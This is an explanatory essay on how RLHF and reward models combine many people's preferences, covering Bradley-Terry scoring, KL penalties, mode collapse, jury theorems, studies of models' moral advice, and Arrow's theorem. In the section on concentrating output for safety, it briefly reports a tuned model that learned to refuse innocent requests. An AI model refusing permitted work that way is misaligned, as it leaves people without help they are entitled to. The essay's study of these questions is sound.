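# Training AI on averaged human judgments: shared values, incoherent blends or collapsed consensus

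## How many people's judgments become one model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into chat assistants, and they rely on other people at nearly every step. Some people wrote the text that the model learns to predict, some write example answers, and some, both workers and users, pick the better of two responses. These people disagree about many things, from how long an answer should be to whether eating meat is wrong, but their contributions all go into a single model. The model's values might be sounder than any contributor's, because individual errors and quirks cancel. They might instead be a patchwork that no consistent person could accept, or they might preserve the majority's view and lose everyone else's. Which outcome to expect depends on what the training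 computes.

### The training steps

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, repeatedly adjusting it to give higher probability to the words that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet tuned as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later training steps, gives an example of the difference those steps make. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of the year 2009, as if continuing a web page. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

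A base model keeps disagreement more or less as it finds it. If some authors continue a sentence one way and some another, both continuations get probability, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. (People who write a lot online therefore count for more than people who do not.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on requests paired with good replies, which it learns to imitate. The model still learns by predicting the next word, as it did in earlier training. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people.

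Writing good responses is slow, and people find it much easier to recognise the better of two, so developers also collect preference data, which are records of which response a person judged better. A worker reads a prompt and two responses, usually from a recent version of the model in training, and clicks on one. Both may be wrong, in which case the record shows only which one the worker thought was less bad.

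To these records the developer fits a reward model, a model that gives each response one number. It is typically the fine-tuned language model again, with a small extra layer that outputs a score. No worker ever wrote down a score, though, so the developer needs some rule that connects scores with clicks. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

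P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the records.

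That last averaging step reduces many people's judgments to one number. Suppose 100 workers compare the same two responses and 73 of them choose A. The best-fitting gap is about 1, whether every worker finds the choice close and would pick A on 73 tries out of 100, or 73 workers are firmly for A and 27 firmly for B. The formula treats clicks as noisy readings of one underlying quality, and a standard reward model's input includes the prompt and the response but not the judge's identity. Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into one, and warns that low agreement among workers can hide real differences in their situations.

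The last step of the 2022 recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes the model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that pursues it without limit ends up with text that scores well and serves nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training searches for the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

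E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

In this expression, x is a prompt and y is a response. The model under training, π, is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability π(y|x). E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π generates, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The reference model, π_ref, is the model from which RLHF starts, normally the one produced by SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

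A small calculation shows how much the outcome depends on β. In this example, response A above scores 1, response B scores 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. The table compares three policies that RLHF might produce.

| Share of A and B in the output | Expected reward | KL from reference | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
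| 73% and 27% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With the strong penalty, the best of the three policies is the one that matches the workers' own split, though this match depends on the even starting point. With the weak penalty, the best is the one that never gives B. The 27 workers and their clicks are the same in both columns. Only the strength of the penalty differs, and an engineer chose that to keep the training stable.

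### Mixture, mean and mode

"Averaging" is used loosely for at least three different operations, which an example from robotics helps separate. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) considers a machine that learns to drive by copying a racing driver, who passes an obstacle on the track sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Say she goes left on 60 laps out of 100 and right on the other 40, steering 30 degrees each time.

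A mixture gives each answer in proportion to how often it occurs. A machine that learns the mixture goes left on about 60 laps and right on about 40, and it gets past the obstacle every time. The mean is the average of the steering angles, here 6 degrees left of straight ahead, and a machine that steers by it hits the obstacle. A machine that learns the mode, the most common answer, goes left on every lap. It avoids the obstacle, but its behavior doesn't show that the driver sometimes went right.

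The learner crashed because it modeled steering angles with a fixed-variance Gaussian, a bell curve whose width cannot change. A bell curve has only one peak, so when the demonstrations have two, the ordinary copying method puts the peak in between. This problem doesn't carry over directly to language models, which assign a separate probability to every possible next word. A language model can put 60% on "left", 40% on "right" and next to nothing on "straight ahead". Two sentences also don't have a midpoint in the way that two angles do. A base model is therefore much closer to a mixture of the text on the internet than to the bland midpoint that people often picture.

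Averaging begins with the reward model, because the judgments it combines are numbers, or choices that the Bradley–Terry formula turns into numbers. RLHF then pushes the output towards the responses with the best combined score, which is a move towards a mode. Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling more concentrated, also favours the mode, but without a reward model. It acts roughly like a majority vote among the answers that the model has learned. The standard pipeline therefore pools judgments first and then concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, which may not be anybody's favourites.

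Suppose half of the workers want a plain yes to some question, half want a plain no, and a third response hedges. Each worker picks their own side's answer over the hedge 62% of the time, and the hedge over the opposing answer 97% of the time. The hedge then beats a plain yes in 38% of the yes camp's comparisons and 97% of the no camp's, about two in three overall, and it does equally well against a plain no. It gets the top score even though neither camp puts it first. A model tuned hard on that score will hedge every time, and to a reader its output will look much like an average of the workers' views, although it is only the highest-scoring response.

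### Forward and reverse KL

Whether a learner spreads out or picks a side depends partly on how its training measures error. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions punish different mistakes. Write P for the target distribution, the thing to copy, and Q for the learner's:

Forward KL: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

Reverse KL: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) · log(Q(y) / P(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Forward KL weights each answer by how common it is in the target, so it heavily penalizes a learner for omitting an answer that people give. Reverse KL weights each answer by how often the learner gives it, so it doesn't directly penalize omissions but does heavily penalize answers that people hardly ever give.

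Suppose the target in the driver example is 59% left, 1% straight ahead and 40% right, with the 1% included to keep the logarithms finite. Three learners are trained to match it.

| Learner | Left | Straight ahead | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 59% | 1% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| One side only | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| One broad hump | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.48 | 1.19 |

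If a learner can't copy the data exactly, training it on forward KL produces the broad hump, and it hits the obstacle on 40% of its laps. A learner trained on reverse KL passes the obstacle on one side. Forward KL is called mass-covering because it spreads probability so that every answer in the data keeps some. Reverse KL concentrates probability on the most probable answers and drops the others, so it is called mode-seeking.

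Ke and colleagues checked the same contrast in a toy problem with three actions, where the expert chose the first two equally often and never the third. The learner could always take the first action, always take the second, or follow a blend that also included the third. The researchers computed the divergences exactly and found that reverse KL was lowest for a single action, except when they made the policies very noisy, while forward KL was lowest for the blend. They recommend reverse KL for tasks of this kind, which is sensible for driving because either side of the obstacle will do. It is less obviously sensible when left and right stand for two groups' answers to a moral question, because if the model drops the answer of 40% of the population, those people lose something even if the remaining answer is perfectly safe.

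The two directions of KL divergence correspond to different training steps, as Lambert's derivations show. The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. Pretraining uses the same loss, so this is true of pretraining too. Maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to an ideal policy, which is the reference model reweighted to make high-scoring responses more probable.

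RLHF minimizes reverse KL, but that alone does not make collapse inevitable. As the top row of the table shows, a learner flexible enough to copy its target exactly has zero error in both directions, so its result depends on the target and not on which direction the training used. The target of SFT is the data, including its splits, whereas the target of RLHF is the ideal policy, which is already lopsided at a low β, as the 73-to-27 example showed. A tuned model can therefore lose the minority's answer either by matching its target perfectly or because training stopped at one peak of a target that had several. The term "mode-seeking" does not distinguish between these two causes, which have different remedies.

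Lambert reports experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on new tasks by reinforcement learning forgot less of their old skills than models trained by SFT. One would expect the opposite from mass-covering and mode-seeking alone. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and so keeps it close to what it already does, while SFT trains it on outside text that may be very different from what it would write. Keeping old skills is not the same as keeping several answers to one question, but the result is still a reason to be careful about using a three-row table to predict what a training method does to a large model.

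### How much of this survives in 2026

Much of the theory about pooled preferences is based on the 2022 recipe, in which human judgments determined nearly everything in training after the base model. Developers now use many other recipes as well.

A newer method of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as sums or code, instead of relying on a score from a reward model trained on human judgments. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, went through long training of this kind before a final stage that combined checkable problems with preference-based reward models. By 2026 several developers, including NVIDIA and DeepSeek, were training ten or more specialist models and then having one final model learn from all of them. Human preferences may shape some of these specialists and have little effect on others.

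Language models now do part of this work too, comparing two responses and recording a preference as a worker would. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than synthetic data. Where people prefer response A to response B by 73 to 27, a consistent AI judge may choose A every time, which removes the disagreement from the data before a reward model is trained on it. The judge has also been trained on human text and, usually, human ratings, so it may pass on an earlier average of people's judgments.

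Rubrics, which are checklists for grading the response to a particular prompt, can still depend heavily on human ratings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested rubrics for long research reports written by AI. General rubrics that people wrote in advance predicted which report readers would prefer barely better than chance. Rubrics that a model generated for each query did much better. The researchers trained the generator by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding agreement with human preferences, so human comparisons were used to shape the rubrics rather than to grade the reports directly.

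Training on written principles is the method least like a tally of opinions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings serve as preference data, but they are based on a model's reading of one company's text, written with comments from outside experts. Anthropic still uses human judgments as well. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) describes post-training as aimed at the values in the constitution, and also mentions paid workers who improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

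Anthropic does not state there what share of the training those workers account for, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data across the field unknown. He also notes that no developer of an open model has released a complete set of human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. He thinks that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data and that companies regard their human data as a serious advantage. Direct human ratings probably make up a smaller part of training now than in 2022, but checkable rewards can replace them only in areas such as mathematics and code. No program can check whether advice was kind or whether an answer about euthanasia was fair. For those, the developer still needs the judgment of workers, an AI judge or the people who wrote a constitution, and whenever it draws on more than one person's judgment, it has to decide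 how to combine them.

### What each outcome would look like

If a model had learned sound shared values, its judgments would be better than those of the people whose judgments trained it. On questions of fact, this is easy to test against an answer key. Questions of value have no answer key, so any test has to be indirect. One could test whether people on opposite sides, after hearing the reasons, accept the model's answer more readily than each other's, and whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Agreement with the majority would not be enough, because a model that simply repeats the majority's view does not improve on the judgment of anyone who already holds it.

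An incoherent blend would produce inconsistent choices. The textbook example is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group can produce one even when each member is perfectly consistent. A standard reward model cannot, because it gives each response a single number and numbers always fall into an order. If the workers' majorities form a cycle, the reward model fits them badly, and its ranking doesn't show the cycle. Evidence of incoherence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a tuned model that treats a principle as decisive in one case and ignores it in the next with no relevant difference between them. People are inconsistent too, so a blend is worse than its sources only if it contradicts itself more than they do individually.

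If 27 people in 100 prefer response B, and the tuned model gives B once in a thousand samples, training has nearly removed their view. This near disappearance of the responses that a minority prefers is called preference collapse. Measuring it requires stating whether the model is compared with its base model or with people, because its responses can vary less than the base model's and still vary as much as people's, or vary as much as the base model's but less than people's. It also matters what B was, because developers want training to remove wrong answers, such as an incorrect sum.

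A single model could show more than one of these patterns, and some of them hide others. A model that has lost every minority view may easily pass a consistency test, and its answers will please most readers. High scores for coherence and popularity are therefore weak evidence of sound values, unless the same test also includes a measure of what happened to the minority's preferred answers.

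## The view that the majority answer is better than its sources

People who answer a question correctly agree with one another, while those who answer it incorrectly often make different mistakes. If this is true of the people whose text and clicks train a language model, then concentrating the model's output on the most common or best-scored answer removes mistakes. The tuned model could then be more reliable than any of them, and most of what it lost in tuning would be noise. This is the most hopeful account of training on pooled judgments, and it rests on a theorem from 1785, recent results about models that imitate people, and experiments in which readers liked a model's moral advice at least as much as a person's.

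### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are statistically independent, so one voter being right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

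If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and larger groups do much better.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 98% |
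| 55% of the time | 57.5% | 63.3% | about 84% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |

The bottom row shows the same theorem in reverse. If voters are right only 40% of the time, the majority answer from 101 of them is almost always wrong, and a single voter picked at random would be right far more often.

Adding voters makes the majority more accurate as long as each voter is right more than half the time. Suppose one voter is right 60% of the time and two more like her join. They change the result only if they both disagree with her. They correct a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. Each further pair can change the result only when a single vote separates the two sides, and it then helps more often than it hurts.

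A language model picks from far more than two possible answers, and having more options lowers the accuracy each voter needs for the group to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an extension by Christian List and Robert Goodin to votes among several options, where the option with the most votes wins. Voters need only choose the correct option more often than any particular wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time. Suppose that 30% of voters, on average, choose the right answer and the other 70% divide evenly among four wrong ones. In a group of 501, the right answer still gets the most votes more than 99.9% of the time.

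No real group matches these figures, because people share evidence and habits of thought and so tend to make some of the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups usually do better than smaller ones.

### How a model can take a vote

Nobody holds a vote when a base model learns from the web. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model that only imitates people can nevertheless outperform every one of them. In their setting, k experts answer questions, each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, and the model learns the resulting mixture perfectly:

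f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Every answer earns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model "transcends" its experts if its average reward is higher than the best expert's.

Their first proposition is that faithful imitation never outperforms the best expert. The mixture's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. If three experts are right 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, a model that samples from the mixture is right 50% of the time, so anyone who knew which expert was best should ask that expert instead.

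Lowering the temperature changes the result because it makes the most common answer more likely. This is commonly done by raising every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescaling the probabilities so they add up to one. An answer with 60% of the probability against a rival with 40% rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most common answer, which amounts to taking a vote. In their second proposition, Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when its most probable answer does.

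Two further propositions describe data for which this happens. One concerns a single expert who usually gives a correct answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread over all the possible answers, so the correct one remains the most common, and a low-temperature copy of the expert outperforms the original. The other concerns specialists, such as three experts who are each perfect in one of three subjects and guess among ten possible answers in the other two. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each subject, every expert scores 40%. A mixture of the three also assigns 40% probability to the right answer, but the guesses are spread out enough that each wrong answer gets less than 7%, so a low-temperature model scores 100%.

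Zhang and colleagues do not address RLHF, but similar arithmetic applies to it. If workers pick the better of two responses 60% of the time, a model that starts from an even split between the two would, after RLHF, give the better one 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The weak penalty that removed the 27 dissenting workers' answer in the earlier example would therefore also make a model more reliable than its raters, provided that the dissenters were mistaken.

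### What the chess models did

Chess is a good test of the idea because ratings measure players' skill and a strong chess program can evaluate each move. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on games from the free website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves as text, without the board, player ratings or rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths.

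At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the propositions imply. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Over 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may make sensible moves for a long time and then blunder at a key moment. Because different players blunder differently, the model gives the sound move more probability than any single blunder, and a low temperature makes the model play it.

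They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that players rated 1000 play like players rated 1500 who make extra random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. To check this, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000, less in the data capped at 1300 and least in the data capped at 1500, which fits the explanation. But the check mainly covers openings and endgames, because almost every position in the middle of a game is unique. Two models with quite different training data also ended up at nearly the same strength, so perhaps a small model that isn't given the board position can't get much stronger than 1500, though three datasets are too few to tell.

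Experimenters have more control in an invented world, where they know every fact and choose who gets it wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write paragraphs about them. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. The correct answer could still be the most common one because the experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities. In a vote between only two options, a majority of such experts would almost always be wrong.

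Abreu and colleagues also identify an exception to the result that plain imitation cannot produce transcendence. That result assumes every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but real people write more about what they know. Say a lawyer and a doctor are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other, and each writes 90% of the text about their own field. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%, while a model that imitates the text faithfully scores 90%, even without a low temperature. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own topics.

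The models could also combine knowledge that no single expert had, though less reliably. On questions that required linking a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another, a larger model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results give no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise. Denoising alone can achieve less than combining knowledge. A model that only removed noise from its sources could give the best of existing moral opinion every time, but it could not arrive at a moral reform that almost nobody had yet proposed.

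### Whether moral questions are like chess positions

The jury theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The question of which chess move is best has one, or close to it. People have long disputed whether moral questions do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that correct answers need not be moral facts that exist apart from human beings. A standard that a society has already built up would be enough, as long as it was in place before the voting began. The right answer can't be defined as whatever most raters choose, because then the majority would be right every time and nobody would learn anything from the vote.

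Given some such standard, there is a good case that much moral error cancels out. A landlord judging whether another landlord may keep a deposit will probably favor the landlord, and a tenant will probably favor the tenant. One reader overlooks the person who isn't in the room, and another overlooks a promise made years ago. Moral advice also depends heavily on ordinary knowledge. An answer about a dying parent's treatment might draw on medicine, law and the experience of families, and few advisers know all three. A model trained on everybody's writing can draw on them together, as in the example of the simulated lawyer and doctor. Raters may not even need to think about the common good. In some jury theorems, each voter judges only what serves their own interest, and the majority's choice still tends to serve the group's interest.

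The comparison with chess is weaker for questions with few possible answers. A chess player has about thirty moves to choose from, so blunders are spread across many moves. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" has only two answers, so everyone who is wrong gives the same one, and pooling helps only if each person is right more than half the time. Open-ended advice is closer to chess because it can go wrong in many ways. Pooling should therefore improve the considerations a model raises more than its verdicts on disputed questions.

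Deferring to experts doesn't supply the missing standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that gave medical ethics advice after learning from a professional ethicist's answers to sample cases. The program required one definitive answer per case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree over cases, principles and entire ethical frameworks.

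Good reasoning doesn't necessarily bring people to the same verdict either. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas with expert-written checklists for grading the reasoning in an answer, includes a small test of this. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group argued for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments earned average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checklists were meant to favor neither side, so the near tie is partly by design. Even so, a model could reason better than most people and score highly on tests like this one, and nobody could tell from the score whether its conclusion was right.

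### Comparing models with people on moral questions

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers have mostly asked people to judge answers without telling them who wrote them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) collected explanations from 68 undergraduates of why ten acts, such as an armed robbery, were or were not wrong. They paired the best student answer for each act with one from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A sample of 286 American adults rated GPT-4's answers as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When the researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified it more often than chance.

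That is an impressive result against selected answers, but a few sentences from an introductory philosophy student are easy to improve on. The model's answers were also somewhat longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to the style of GPT-4's language.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with a much stronger human adviser and took more care to match style. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, all published after GPT-4's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The judges were 100 laypeople, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy),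 who did not know the source of the advice.

Some judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Other judges saw both replies and chose the more useful one.

| Judges | Share of choices for GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 59.6% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
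| All | 57% |

Only the results for laypeople and for the whole sample were statistically significant, and just 11 experts took part in this comparison. In a later experiment with 642 people, those who read both replies without knowing the sources chose GPT-4's slightly more often than Appiah's. Those asked to choose an adviser before seeing any advice chose a human 72.6% of the time.

Readers, including some well-qualified ones, judged a 2023 model's advice to be as good as one distinguished ethicist's. That is considerably better than one would expect if averaging produced incoherent advice. But it does not show moral transcendence, because advice can be useful to readers without being right, and they may find it useful partly because it agrees with what they already think. Neither study varied the temperature or tested the base model, so their results cannot separate the effect of pooling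 many people's judgments from the effects of training on good examples or of fluent writing.

Newer comparisons use stronger models and a different measure. In one part of *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 write grading checklists for 100 MoReBench dilemmas, as human philosophers had done, and an AI judge checks whether each of the philosophers' points appears in the models' lists. This is fairer than grading a model's essay against a checklist it wasn't given. But a model gets no credit for a sound point that the philosopher missed, so on this measure it can match the philosopher but not do better.

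If models worked like a majority vote, their verdicts should exaggerate people's preferences. The *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* partly tests this. It gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another, and measured how much each feature of a character changed the chance of being spared. Most versions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, favored law-abiding characters by 0.8, compared with 0.4 for people, and favored humans over pets by 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. Both results are consistent with a vote. But the models' preferences based on age were weaker than people's, at 0.2 compared with 0.5, and a vote would have strengthened those too. Something else in training must have reduced them, perhaps an effort to discourage age discrimination.

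Forced choices like these are fragile evidence. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the spread of models' judgments on real-life dilemmas with the spread of people's. The two were close where people largely agreed and much further apart where people were divided. A model that always gave the majority answer would produce the same pattern. If 95% of people condemn an act and the model always condemns it, the two differ by five percentage points, but if only 60% condemn it, they differ by 40. People are also most likely to want advice when opinion is divided, and a 60% majority is weak evidence unless its members are right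 more often than not.

Voting also can't remove a mistake that most people make. In *A moral Turing test*, two older OpenAI models reproduced a well-known human pattern, in which people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they must push the victim by hand. Philosophers disagree about whether that reluctance is a bias or a sound moral response. If it is a bias, the models learned it from people.

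### The safety case for concentrating the output

One argument for concentration doesn't depend on the majority being wise. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores how to use very capable language models safely by having them predict what people would write, such as the work of a safety researcher on a run of good days. The plan relies on the model producing text that a person might really have written.

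A base model offers no such guarantee. Forward KL only weakly penalizes a model for putting some probability on text that no human would write. Even if the chance of such a lapse is only one in a thousand at each word, a 1,000-word answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. RLHF uses reverse KL, which discourages these lapses, at least if one treats human approval as a measure of how likely a person would be to say something. Tuned models often settle on one well-rewarded way of responding. Hubinger and colleagues call this mode collapse and suggest that it might even be desirable for safety. The chess models improved for a similar reason, since a single mistake can ruin a game, as it can a long task.

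Hubinger and colleagues are fairly tentative about this. They also see mode collapse as a sign that RLHF departs from its theoretical ideal and may do so in more troubling ways. Their example of collapse is a model that learned to avoid harm by refusing innocent requests. A high reward score also doesn't guarantee that a person would have written the text.

The argument also supports removing only what nobody would say, not an answer that 40% of people give. A developer could discard only the very improbable continuations at each step and leave a 60-to-40 split nearly unchanged. Strong tuning towards a single best-scored response removes both the strange text and the 40% answer, but only removing the strange text makes the model safer in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues mean.

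## The view that a group's preferences may have no coherent average

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that one answer is correct. Condorcet also studied people who want different things, and found that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model still ranks the three options, so part of its ranking must come from something other than the group's preferences.

### Three raters and a cycle

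Suppose a user asks an assistant what it thinks of her first novel, which isn't good. The assistant could give a blunt critique (A), mostly encourage her and add a few tips (B), or decline to judge and recommend a writers' group (C). Three raters rank these responses.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | Wants the user to get as much feedback as possible |
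| 2 | B | C | A | Wants to spare her feelings |
| 3 | C | A | B | Thinks machines shouldn't judge novels, but dislikes flattery more than bluntness |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever response the assistant gives, two of the three raters would have preferred the same other response.

No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scores must also match the size of each majority. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores can do this exactly only if the required gaps between them sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. A two-to-one majority requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the gaps around this loop sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Dong, Yu and Poupart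 (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate this sum for the same majorities.

Training still produces scores. The three responses are in symmetrical positions, so the best fit gives them all the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, even though each pair had a clear two-to-one majority. Choices made at random would lead to the same reward model. RLHF then favors none of the three, and the tuned model keeps whatever preference the reference model had.

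When the groups are less symmetrical, the winner depends on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Three established voting rules produce three different orders from these votes.

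| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second place | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly remove the option with the fewest first places | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle | B, C, A |

Every option wins under one of the rules, although the voters and their rankings are the same throughout.

### Arrow's theorem

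The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid the problem. He considered every possible procedure that takes each person's ranking of some fixed options, with ties allowed, and returns a collective preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any combination of rankings that people might submit.
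- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the result orders x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where anyone places a third option.

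The theorem is that no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options and a finite number of people. Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies every condition except social ordering, which it violates whenever the majority preferences form a cycle.

A standard proof uses the same three rankings as the novel example. A set of people is decisive if the result ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does and everyone else ranks y above x. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. The proof splits a decisive set into two parts. Everyone in the first part ranks the options ABC, everyone in the second ranks them BCA, and everyone outside the set ranks them CAB. Both parts prefer B to C, so the result ranks B above C. If the result also ranks A above C, it matches the first part's preference and goes against everyone else's. If it doesn't, B is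 above C and C is at least level with A, so B is above A, which only the second part prefers.

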